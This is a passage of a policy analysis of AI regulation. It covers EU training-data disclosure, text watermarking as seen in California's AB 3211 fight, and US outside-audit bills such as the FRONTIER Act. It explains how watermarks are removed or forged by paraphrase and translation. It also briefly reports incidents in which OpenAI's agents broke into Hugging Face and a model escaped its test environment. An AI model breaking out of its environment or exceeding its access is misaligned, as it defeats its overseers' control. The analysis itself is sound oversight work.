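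OpenAI signed the code, and in August 2025 it also wrote to Governor Newsom that California should treat a developer as compliant with the state's rules if it had signed a parallel framework such as the EU code, or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. A company would be unlikely to propose this if it thought the code unworkable. But the proposal also served OpenAI's interests, because one set of duties would have replaced two. It would also have given a signature more weight in California than in the EU, where even full adherence to the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

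### The duty to summarise training data

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. Because this duty is in the Act itself, Meta can't avoid it by refusing to sign the code. It also covers free and open-source models, which are exempt from the code's documentation commitments unless they carry systemic risk, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest exercise their rights.

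The Commission published a template for the training-data summary on 24 July 2025. A provider identifies the model, describes its data sources, and explains how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. The section on sources covers public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data, which is material that other AI models generated. For scraped data, the provider lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content it took from them. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

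The summary is separate from the code's Model Documentation Form, which providers fill in for regulators and for companies that build on their models. Microsoft's trade-secret objections concerned the form. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, the company asked to report the amount of data in ranges instead of to two significant figures, and to leave out its methods for producing synthetic data. It also wanted to describe the effects of unusual design choices without describing the choices.

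### Trade secrets

Whether a disclosure reveals a trade secret depends on what a competitor could do with it. In the public template, a provider of a text model ticks one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle band is 10,000 times the bottom. A competitor would learn almost nothing from the band a provider ticks, and some companies volunteer much more. Meta, for example, announced in 2024 that it had trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens.

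A list of websites reveals more, but website owners can already see many companies' crawlers in their visitor records. The commercially valuable facts are more likely to be how a company filtered the text, the proportions in which it mixed different kinds of text, and the order in which it used them in training. The template doesn't require that much detail.

Microsoft's objection is stronger for synthetic data, because disclosing a good method of generating it could let a rival copy an expensive result. But Microsoft's technical report on Phi-4, a small model it released in December 2024, describes at some length how its researchers generated such data. The company may reserve its best methods for models whose weights it doesn't publish. Still, the report shows that synthetic data generation as a whole isn't secret, so a regulator should ask which details would cause harm if disclosed.

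The form is also confidential. A regulator could leak it, but harm would be much less likely than if developers had to publish the same facts. After the final text appeared, the trade association BSA (2025), which represents Microsoft and Adobe among others, praised the code's improved protection of trade secrets.

The risk of copyright lawsuits gives companies another reason to withhold this information. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A developer that fears a similar suit benefits from vague disclosure even if no rival could use the details. This may explain why companies fought harder over copyright than over outside evaluators. Some claims about trade secrets may still be true, but a regulator should ask whether the company is more worried about competitors or lawsuits.

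Writers' groups think developers have to disclose too little. Nina George of the European Writers' Council told Corporate Europe Observatory that without a title-by-title list, authors "can neither file complaints nor check if opt-outs are respected". These groups have a financial interest too, but the limitation is easy to confirm. A newspaper can check a list of domains to see whether a developer scraped its site, but a novelist can't tell from that list whether a collection of books included hers.

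### The burden, and projects that publish everything

Most of the work of writing a summary is finding the records. Suppose a developer has scraped 20 million domains and logged how much text came from each. A programmer can probably add up the totals, sort them and export the top 2 million names within a day. If nobody kept logs, or the developer bought the data from a supplier that won't disclose its sources, producing the same list could take months or be impossible.

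The infeasibility claim is therefore most plausible for old models. The Commission allowed for this by giving providers until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the duty began. If providers still can't recover some of the information, or if recovering it would be a disproportionate burden, they may say so and explain the gap. The claim is much weaker for new models, because developers know before training what they will have to record.

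Apertus, a model that two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, is a useful test. Its developers published a summary for the EU along with the model. The largest version has 70 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per weight per token:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

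That is a little under the Act's threshold for systemic risk, so the project was large, though it used far less compute than the biggest commercial models. If a publicly funded group could document data on that scale, the cost can't be prohibitive for Google or Meta.

Other projects disclose far more than the template requires. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes the trillions of tokens of text used to train its OLMo models, along with the software that processed them. Pleias, a French company that signed the code of practice, has released a training corpus of public-domain and openly licensed material.

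These examples show that such large datasets can be documented, but they are weaker evidence about trade secrets. Apertus and OLMo exist partly to demonstrate openness, so their developers lose little by disclosing. They also chose their data with publication in mind. A company that gathered its data earlier and less carefully has more work to do to document it and faces more legal risk in disclosing it. IBM is better evidence, because it sells AI commercially and still scored 95 out of 100 in the transparency index that Wan and colleagues compiled. However, IBM earns much of its money from services, so it may depend less than OpenAI does on keeping its training methods secret.

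### Compliance in 2026

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to demand information from providers whether or not they signed the code. Before then, nobody outside the companies and the AI Office could say how closely signatories had followed the safety chapter, because signatories' model reports to the AI Office are largely confidential.

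In July 2026, OpenAI published an account of how its practices match the code. Such an account gives regulators and former employees specific claims to dispute, and a false one could be costly now that the Commission can impose fines. But it is still a company's description of its own conduct, written just before enforcement began. A reader could judge what such an account says about outside evaluators if it stated who tested the model, which version they received, how many days they had, and whether the company relied on either exception. A developer can give all four details without revealing how it trains its models or how to misuse them, so trade secrets would be a poor reason to leave them out.

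## Watermarking AI-written text

In the spring of 2024, trade groups told California's legislators that no program could watermark text, so nobody could obey a bill that required it. OpenAI already had such a program. According to press reports that August, it had been ready for about a year, and OpenAI had held it back partly for fear of losing users. Outsiders rarely learn what a developer knew when trade groups called a rule impossible.

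A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Legislators hoped watermarks would help readers, teachers and online platforms recognise AI-written text.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A watermark changes how the software makes the random pick. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe Google DeepMind's version, SynthID-Text, which works in three steps:

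1. The software combines the previous four tokens with a secret key to produce a number called a seed.
2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary several scores of 0 or 1, in effect by tossing coins. Nobody can predict the scores without the key.
3. The software draws a group of candidates, for example eight, using the model's usual probabilities. The candidates compete in pairs, and the one with the higher first score wins. The second scores decide the next round, and so on until one token is left.

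Likely tokens still win most often, because they make up most of the candidates. Averaged over all seeds, each token's chance of winning equals the probability the model gave it. But the winners have more scores of 1 than chance would produce. Anyone with the key can recompute the scores for a document and average them. Human writing should average about 0.5, and watermarked writing somewhat more.

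Longer texts are easier to detect because chance matters less. Suppose each token has only one score, and the watermark raises the share of 1s from 50% to 60%. Suppose also that the detector's threshold is high enough to flag only 1% of human texts by mistake. For a text of *n* tokens, that threshold is about:

0.5 + 2.33 × (0.5 / √*n*)

| Length in tokens | Share of 1s needed to flag a text | Watermarked texts caught |
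|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 37% |
| 200 | 58% | 70% |
| 400 | 56% | 96% |
| 800 | 54% | Over 99.9% |

SynthID-Text gets more evidence from each token because it uses many scores, so these figures illustrate the pattern and not its actual performance.

The watermark is weak in predictable text. If someone asks for the capital of France, nearly all the candidates are "Paris", so the scores have little effect on the output. Edits also weaken the watermark, because changing one token removes the pattern there and in the next four tokens, whose seeds depended on it. If an editor changes one token in every 20, a quarter of the scores become random, and the detector in the example catches about 75% of 400-token texts instead of 96%. Translating a text or having another model rewrite it changes nearly every token and leaves little to detect.

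### What the rules required

The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic content, including text, in a machine-readable form. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024) quotes the Act's explanation that the methods should be reliable and robust "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may also consider the limits of each type of content.

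California's AB 3211, which Assemblymember Buffy Wicks introduced in February 2024, was stricter. Early versions required developers to put "imperceptible and maximally indelible" watermarks into everything their systems generated, including text, and to give the public a tool for reading them. Penalties could reach $1 million or 5% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever was higher. By June, the bill defined a "maximally indelible" watermark as one designed to be as hard to remove as the state of the art allowed, so it did not have to be impossible to remove.

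The April version would also have banned distributing open-source systems whose watermarking function could be removed, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024). Users can easily remove such a function from a model they have downloaded, so this would have banned most open models.

A second bill, SB 942, required large providers to offer a detection tool and to add visible and hidden marks. Newsom signed it in September 2024. The final law covers images, video and audio but not text, and legislators later postponed it to August 2026.

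### The claim that text watermarks were impossible

The trade group TechNet led a coalition against AB 3211 that included the California Chamber of Commerce. In an alert about the bill's 18 April version, the coalition wrote that "there isn't a program that can watermark text". The alert is undated, so it may have preceded 14 May, when Google DeepMind (2024) announced that it had extended its SynthID watermark to text.

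The claim was false even in April. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, had described the company's prototype in a public lecture in November 2022. Researchers at the University of Maryland published another method, with working code, two months later. The coalition may have meant that no widely used product had a text watermark. That would have been a better argument, since Dathathri and colleagues believe Google's was the first large-scale deployment, but a lack of products doesn't make a duty impossible to meet.

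In a letter of 11 June, TechNet (2024) softened the claim, writing that text watermarking was "still in its infancy" and compliance "nearly impossible", but later repeated that "platforms cannot watermark text content". TechNet also wrote that many of its companies were at the forefront of watermarking, so it could have checked the claim with them. The Senate committee's staff checked it against a news article. Their analysis quotes the original sentence and then describes Google's announcement of the previous month.

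The coalition had better arguments about other parts of the bill. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules*, the software association BSA called AB 3211 "unworkable", partly because of its short deadlines for reporting watermark failures. BSA also objected to the duty to provide verification tools. An attacker with unlimited access to a detector can keep editing a text until the detector stops flagging it, so a public tool makes the watermark easier to defeat. A later text of the bill, in AGORA's *California AB 3211 (Digital Content Provenance Standards)* (2024), let providers limit access for this reason.

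### Who changed position

Wicks also agreed to postpone the duties to July 2026 and cut the penalties. The later text replaced "maximally indelible" with "difficult to remove" and covered only images, video and audio.

OpenAI then supported the bill, as Tong reported in *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring ‘watermarking’ of synthetic content*. Microsoft and Adobe, both members of BSA, also supported it, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI, Microsoft, and Adobe Back California’s AI Watermarking Bill*. Their support is some evidence that these companies would not oppose every rule. But the bill required little change from OpenAI, which was already attaching provenance data to images from its DALL-E 3 model. Jason Kwon, who signed OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 the same month, wrote about avoiding confusion with "photorealistic" AI content. Because the bill no longer covered text,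 OpenAI could support it without having to release its text watermark.

On 26 August, TechNet (2024) still opposed the bill but no longer mentioned text. It argued that platforms couldn't reliably label everything their users uploaded, especially video and audio, and that only a handful of recording devices could attach provenance data. These objections were specific enough to check, for instance by counting the cameras on sale that had the feature. TechNet proposed instead that each manufacturer offer at least one product with it. The Senate set the bill aside on 31 August without a final vote.

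### The tool OpenAI had not released

The Wall Street Journal revealed OpenAI's watermarking tool on 4 August 2024, citing internal documents and people familiar with the matter. Staff had debated the tool for roughly two years. One person told the newspaper that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button" (quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*).

Two of the figures lost important conditions as other outlets repeated them. The tool was 99.9% effective, but only on enough new text. *OpenAI's unreleased ChatGPT detector* includes that condition, but BGR's opening summary omits it. The figure came from OpenAI's internal documents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Afraid to Release ChatGPT Detection Tool That Might Piss Off Cheaters*, and outsiders had no chance to reproduce it. It also doesn't measure how often the tool would flag human writing. If the tool wrongly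 flagged one human-written essay in 1,000, and schools checked ten million such essays, there would be 10,000 false accusations.

The other figure came from an April 2023 survey of ChatGPT users. Nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't, according to a passage quoted in *4th August 2024* (Willison, 2024). BGR wrote that about a third would "stop using" it, a much stronger claim. In the same survey, 69% expected detection technology to lead to false accusations. In a separate survey that OpenAI commissioned that month, people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one.

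OpenAI replied the same day by updating its May post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). The company called its watermarking method "highly accurate", even after local changes such as paraphrasing, but less robust when someone translated the whole text, had another model reword it or used a simple trick with inserted characters. It concluded that bad actors could trivially get around the watermark.

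OpenAI also worried that the watermark could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid. A watermark detector looks for a pattern that ChatGPT put in the text, so it would mostly be right that these writers had used AI, but they might then be judged unfairly for it. Detectors that guess from style have a different known problem, which is that they may mistake a non-native speaker's own prose for a machine's. OpenAI's concern is reasonable, but it depends on what schools and employers do with the result. OpenAI mentioned research on the point but gave no figures.

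OpenAI published the original post on 7 May, two weeks before the Assembly passed AB 3211 by 62 votes to 0. That version described the company's work on images and audio but not its text watermark. OpenAI didn't sign TechNet's letters, and there is no evidence that it approved their wording. But it had the best evidence against the claim and didn't share it with legislators. Legislators who knew of Aaronson's lecture could have asked for the test results and treated a refusal as a reason to doubt the claim.

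### What Google tested

In October 2024, Google DeepMind published the SynthID-Text paper in *Nature* and released the software, as Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reported. To find out whether users would notice the watermark, Dathathri and colleagues sent some queries to a watermarked version of Google's chatbot, Gemini, and a similar number to the ordinary version, then compared about 20 million responses. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and that of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%, neither of which was statistically significant.

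In a smaller test, people compared an open model's answers to 3,000 questions with and without the watermark, and showed no significant preference. The watermark slowed that model by 0.57%. These results are strong evidence that a company can watermark text without making it worse or slowing the model much.

However, the live test measured quality, not detection. Dathathri and colleagues tested detection on smaller open models, where their watermark was easier to detect than comparable watermarks. The researchers all worked for Google, which benefits if the public thinks its AI is responsible. But they published the method and software, so outsiders could test it, and they acknowledged that rewriting weakens the watermark, that attackers may learn to forge it, and that it is hard to make people who run open models apply it.

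### Robustness, usefulness and lost users

OpenAI was right that a determined person can remove a text watermark. Hanlin Zhang, Boaz Barak and colleagues argued in 2023 that, under fairly general assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark without noticeably harming the text. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (2025) found that Google's watermark became much harder to detect after the text was paraphrased, or translated into another language and back. In 2024 Nikola Jovanović and colleagues at ETH Zurich reported that an attacker could also forge several leading watermarks for under $50, and so could make a person's own writing look AI-generated.

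But a watermark doesn't have to survive every attack to be useful. Suppose 1,000 students hand in AI-written essays of 400 tokens, 700 of them unchanged and 300 rewritten by a second model. The detector in the earlier example would catch about 675 of the 1,000. That would help a school a good deal, but watermarking would do almost nothing against a disinformation campaign, whose organisers would rewrite everything. Hyperdimensional's *California's Other Big AI Bill* made a similar criticism of AB 3211, that watermarks mostly fail against people who intend to deceive. Legislators should therefore decide whom they want to catch before asking whether watermarking works.

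The fear of losing users is a commercial objection. It may well have been justified, although people who tell a survey that they would use a product less don't always do so. Willison thought it decisive because determined cheats would switch to a model without a watermark, so a company that added one would lose customers and achieve little.

This reasoning is stronger against a voluntary watermark than against a law. In its survey, OpenAI asked about a rival that had no watermark, and a law covering every large provider would remove most of that disadvantage, though some users would still move to open models. The survey therefore partly supports regulation, because it helps explain why a company might not release a working tool on its own. Google added a watermark in 2024 without waiting for OpenAI, but a company loses fewer users over a watermark if the public has no detector for it.

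### The EU's marking rules in 2026

Unlike California's legislators, the EU kept AI-written text in its rules. The duty to mark AI-generated content began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, and carries the same maximum fines as the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The Brussels Times reported that the AI Office supervises companies that offer a system built on their own model. That would include OpenAI for ChatGPT and Google for Gemini.

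A voluntary code explains how to comply. The European Commission published the final text on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). More than 180 organisations had signed by the time the duty began, compared with the 21 that signed the whole GPAI code. The Commission says it will focus enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code.

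The number of signatories is weak evidence that text watermarks work, because the code covers both providers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them. A newspaper that promises to label deepfakes doesn't need to watermark anything. The relevant signatures are those of companies that run large language models, and these companies have promised only to mark content, not to make the marks impossible to remove.

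The words "technically feasible" also allow the argument California had over its bill to recur each time an official enforces the Act. A provider could tell the AI Office that marking short or heavily edited text isn't feasible. It would probably be right about a 50-token message, but the claim would be hard to believe for an 800-token essay without test results. The office could ask what share of watermarked texts the provider detects at each length, before and after common edits, and how often it flags human writing. It could also run Google's published software on an open model and compare the results.

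## Outside audits in the United States: objections and later reversals

SB 1047 would have required covered developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2026. Some critics said auditors had no standards to apply. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and Anthropic was circulating a federal bill that provided for outside evaluation. Whether this shows that the earlier objection was insincere depends on who made it and what kind of audit they had in mind.

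### What critics said auditors lacked

In its August 2024 letter, Andreessen Horowitz complained of "the lack of standardized metrics and benchmarks for assessing AI safety", which it said would make audits challenging for both auditors and companies. The firm claimed that audits would be difficult, not that they were infeasible. Outsiders could assess this claim, as they could Meta's complaint about benchmarks.

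The strength of the objection depends on what the auditor has to decide. Suppose a developer's SSP promises that two teams will test every model for help with biological weapons before release. An auditor can check whether the developer kept this promise by asking for the test records, checking the dates and interviewing both teams. That requires access and some technical knowledge, but not an agreed measure of AI safety. The auditor would need a standard of adequate testing to decide whether two teams are enough, and in 2024 there was no agreed standard.

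As Anthropic pointed out to Governor Newsom, SB 1047 required auditors to measure compliance with the whole bill. They had to check whether a developer had followed its own safety and security protocol (SSP) and whether it had taken "reasonable care". The objection was sound about the second task. Legislators could have met it by limiting audits to the first.

Andreessen Horowitz also complained that the bill didn't protect confidential information in these reports, so a competitor might obtain it through a public-records request. This was a reasonable objection to the drafting, and a few lines exempting the reports from such requests would have fixed it.

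Anthropic was more concerned about who would write the rules. A state agency could set binding requirements for auditors, although its guidance to developers was not binding. Developers had to hire an auditor but didn't have to adopt the auditor's recommendations. Amodei feared that officials might use these arrangements to bring back some of the pre-harm enforcement that legislators had just removed. But he thought they could lead to clear standards and "a well-functioning audit ecosystem" if the state implemented them well.

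Elsewhere in the letter, Amodei listed outside auditors among the ways to keep regulation adaptable. He also suggested a system of private regulators with an incentive to prevent catastrophes. Anthropic's later support for outside evaluation is therefore less of a reversal than it looks.

### From California to Illinois

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed adding a narrower audit requirement to SB 53, under which outsiders would check each year whether developers had followed their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started in 2030 to give what the committee called a "nascent" auditing industry time to grow. The narrower scope addressed most of the 2024 objection, since auditors would not have had to judge whether a protocol was good enough. But the law that Newsom signed contained no mandatory audits, so Anthropic's endorsement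 of SB 53 doesn't show whether it would have accepted them.

Two other California bills of 2025 dealt with who should do outside audits. SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, who would then have gained some protection in lawsuits. These organisations would have had to develop standards. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and follow rules on independence. This would have helped to exclude auditors with conflicts of interest, but it would not have given the remaining auditors a definition of what counts as safe. Neither bill became law that year.

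Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. IAPP's *A View from DC* calls this requirement the main difference between the bill and the laws in California and New York. The legislature passed SB 315 shortly before June 2026, so auditors have at least a year and a half to prepare.

Federal proposals then began to include audits. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require large developers to hire "independent verification organizations" licensed by the director of a federal AI standards centre, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

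Hendrix (2026) reported in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the trade associations BSA and ITIC supported the draft. BSA had called California's watermarking bill unworkable two years earlier, so its support for a draft with compulsory audits is notable. But the draft would also have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies develop models. A trade association might accept audits it dislikes in return for that override, so BSA's support is weak evidence that it thinks the audits will work.

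### Promises with no law behind them

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors. ANI reported that month that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made the same pledge for his company.

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for a long period, while an auditor usually examines its records at intervals. The difference matters when something goes wrong quickly. OpenAI's agents spent three days breaking into Hugging Face in July, and an annual audit might not have examined those days until the following summer. However, an embedded evaluator relies on the company for access and perhaps for a salary, and may hesitate to criticise colleagues. The value of the pledges depends heavily on who picks the evaluators and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

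On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Meta's signature is the closest thing to a reversal. In 2024 Meta's Rob Sherman objected to a mandate to meet standards that didn't exist, and two years later the company agreed in principle to an external auditor. But nobody can enforce the promise, so Meta risked little by signing it. The company could still believe that auditors lack proper standards, and expect to negotiate with its auditor about what to examine.

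### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan later split their draft into 11 bills. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that they introduced the safety provisions separately on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) separates the two questions that SB 1047 had combined and applies the harder one only to the biggest companies.

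| Developer of a model above 10^26 operations | Revenue over the past three years | Spending on AI development over the same period | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual audit of whether it followed its own safety framework |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, plus an assessment at least every six months of whether its precautions are adequate |

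The developer chooses and pays the auditor for the annual audit. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. A very large developer must hire an organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security for the adequacy assessment.

Each organisation that applies for a licence under the bill has to propose its own benchmarks and methods and explain how it will keep them up to date, so the bill doesn't assume that agreed standards exist. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if new technology makes those methods obsolete. She must also revoke it if models the organisation verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the organisation had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

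Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has championed this approach, supports the bill for much the same reason that Andreessen Horowitz gave for opposing audits. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, said that AI is "hard to measure" and changes faster than laws can. He concluded that the government should license competing verifiers instead of writing the tests into law. Fathom has a stake in the idea's success, but Freedman's statement that AI is hard to measure is more credible because it is awkward for an advocate of measurement to make.

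Licensing doesn't solve the problem of standards. An assessor has to judge whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $1 billion of benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. An assessor who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 expects a loss of $100 million and finds the precautions adequate. Another, who puts it at 1 in 100, expects a loss of $10 billion and finds them inadequate. There is too little data on AI catastrophes to show which estimate is better. The Under Secretary would therefore face part of the same difficulty when deciding whose methods deserve a licence.

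The sponsors dealt more successfully with the shortage of auditors. The duty to obtain an adequacy assessment begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an organisation with capacity to take on a client. If no organisation qualifies, no developer is in breach. As with the EU code's exception for providers that can't find evaluators, the duty might never take effect. Here, a slow Under Secretary could cause that by delaying the first licence.

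They also addressed the complaint about secrets. Companies may redact the public copies of reports to protect trade secrets and security, and the government's copies are exempt from federal freedom-of-information requests. Assessors still get the unredacted records and must disclose any material limit on what they could see.

If an assessor recommends a change, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the assessor then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill penalizes developers that don't answer, but has no specific penalty for those that answer and then do too little. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, which could partly fill this gap. Fathom wants the government to have more power at this stage to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

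### Who could halt a model

In October 2026 Politico reported the terms of a bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with congressional offices. The table below compares that bill with the FRONTIER Act, using Exame (2026) and Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*.

| Question | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
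| Who chooses the evaluators? | The developer, though very large developers also need a licensed organisation | Apparently the developer |
| Who pays them? | The developer | Possibly the developer |
| Who licenses or oversees them? | The Under Secretary licenses those who assess adequacy | The Commerce Department oversees them |
| How much harm must be at stake before anyone can halt a model? | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
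| Who can halt a model? | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |

The figure of 50 deaths in Anthropic's bill includes serious injuries, and the FRONTIER Act had used the same numbers three months earlier, though Truthout's headline presents the figure as a remarkable feature of Anthropic's bill. Both proposals also require the risk to be imminent. The objection that this threshold is too high applies to both bills.

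The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft differ mainly in who decides first. Under the Act, the Secretary can issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, then a final order lasting 90 days that can be renewed only with a fresh finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before it could stop anything, by showing that the risk was imminent and explaining why a milder measure would not be enough.

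While the two sides argue, a model would therefore stay off under the FRONTIER Act and on under Anthropic's draft. If a model earns $50 million a day, a mistaken 45-day halt would cost its developer $2.25 billion, more than the smallest financial disaster either bill covers. This is a fair reason to want a check on the Secretary. But a catastrophe could cost far more than $1 billion, and the public would bear most of the loss. In an emergency, a judge can act within days or even hours, so asking one first would cause less delay if the government already has its evidence.

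A judge deciding whether a model is about to cause a disaster would get most of that evidence from the developer and the evaluators. The evaluators' independence therefore matters even more in Anthropic's proposal than in a system where officials can act on a preliminary finding.

### Criticism from Americans for Responsible Innovation

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, criticised Anthropic's draft on 19 October. ARI argued that under the draft, developers could write their own safety criteria and later relax them, and the government would have too little power to test and inspect models. It wanted the government to set mandatory standards. ARI also praised the draft for the access it gave evaluators and for turning voluntary promises into legal duties, as Exame reported.

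ARI also thought the draft would override too many state protections. This objection wasn't specific to Anthropic. ARI's president, Brad Carson, had already called the overriding of state laws in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft a "generational mistake", according to ArcaMax.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, had responded to some of these concerns the day before ARI published its criticism. He said the company would rewrite the section on state laws to let states keep a role in matters such as standards for evaluators and developers' ability to shut down models. It was also discussing stronger incident reporting and ways to stop companies from picking evaluators who would give convenient results. But he defended safeguards on the power to halt a model, saying a government could abuse that power.

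Cimino's point about abuse is a policy argument, but Anthropic has relevant experience because the federal order in June had led it to cut off all its customers. It also has an interest in making such orders harder to obtain.

ARI's complaint about standards conflicts with the premise of the 2024 objection. If nobody knows what adequate testing is, the government can't yet write good mandatory standards either. The FRONTIER Act takes a middle course in which developers write their own frameworks, but the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements and reviews them every year.

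Trahan is now changing the bill. On 19 November, according to Broadband Breakfast, she released a summary of a new version that would keep stricter state laws in force. She had not published the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes, but Trahan may go ahead without him, since Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January.

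### Why companies now accept audits

Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena in September that large developers and safety advocates both supported third-party auditing. Grouping the companies together as "the industry" makes the change in position look larger than it was. Andreessen Horowitz had complained about missing metrics, but Anthropic and OpenAI made the pledges on embedded evaluators. Anthropic had been open to audits in 2024, and OpenAI hadn't mentioned them in its letter on SB 1047. The change that did occur has at least three possible explanations.

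One explanation is that the science matured. Developers have more experience of testing than they had in 2024, and published safety frameworks give auditors something to check. But if agreed standards now existed, a bill could refer to them. Under the FRONTIER Act, each assessor would instead propose its own. By Amodei's 2024 forecast, prescriptive rules might have made sense from about August 2026. Two months after that, his company, Anthropic, proposed a bill that, on ARI's reading, still let developers write their own criteria. Either Anthropic thinks best practices are not yet settled, or it would rather the government not prescribe them.

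Incidents may have changed minds too. In a release introducing the FRONTIER Act, Rep. Lori Trahan's office cited a model that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. One endorser of the bill, in a statement collected by Capitol Releases, also cited "the past few weeks" as a reason for federal evaluation. Both pledges on embedded evaluators followed in September. But before the July intrusion, Illinois had already passed its audit requirement, Obernolte and Trahan had released theirs, and Anthropic had been advocating its own framework since June. Public alarm can't explain those earlier steps, although companies may have been reacting to problems that outsiders hadn't yet heard about. OpenAI, for example, had detected irregular activity in May.

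The remaining explanation is that companies came to expect an audit law and preferred one they could shape. This fits the terms of Anthropic's bill and the trade associations' support for a draft that overrode state laws. It explains the pledges less well, because a company that lets outsiders work in its offices risks embarrassment without getting a favourable law. However, a voluntary arrangement lets the company set the first example of outside evaluation.

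The evidence so far favours a mixture of the last two explanations. Companies' wish to shape the rules best explains the legislative proposals, and the incidents probably explain why Anthropic and OpenAI made their pledges when they did. Better science is the weakest explanation, so the premise of the 2024 objection was largely true and still is. Critics drew a weak conclusion from it, because an auditor doesn't need a standard measure of safety to check whether a company kept its promises.

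Trahan's revision offers a partial test. It keeps outside audits but stops overriding stricter state laws, which was one of the main attractions for industry. Suppose a legislator considers the three explanations equally likely for a company that supported the earlier version. She thinks the company has an 80% chance of continuing to support the audits if science or incidents persuaded it, but only a 20% chance if it mainly wanted to shape the law. If it drops its support, the probability that it wanted to shape the law rises from one in three to two in three:

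0.8 / (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8) = 0.67

If the company keeps supporting the audits, that probability falls to about one in nine. She should ask about the audits separately from the rest of the bill, because a company could sincerely want auditors but dislike the new treatment of state laws.

This test can't separate better science from the effect of incidents. She could separate them by checking whether two assessors, working separately with the same model and records, reach similar conclusions. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order repeat assessments to check an earlier finding, so the law could produce this evidence. Dated internal memos would also help. The July intrusion can't have been the reason if a company's engineers were recommending outside audits in 2025 because they had found methods they trusted, but it probably was if the subject first appears in the week after the intrusion.

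## Ways to check a developer's claim independently

Dated memos and repeat assessments could show why companies changed their minds about audits, but a legislator will rarely have either before she votes. She can check a developer's claim in other ways, some of which take a staff member only a few days.

### Find someone who already complies

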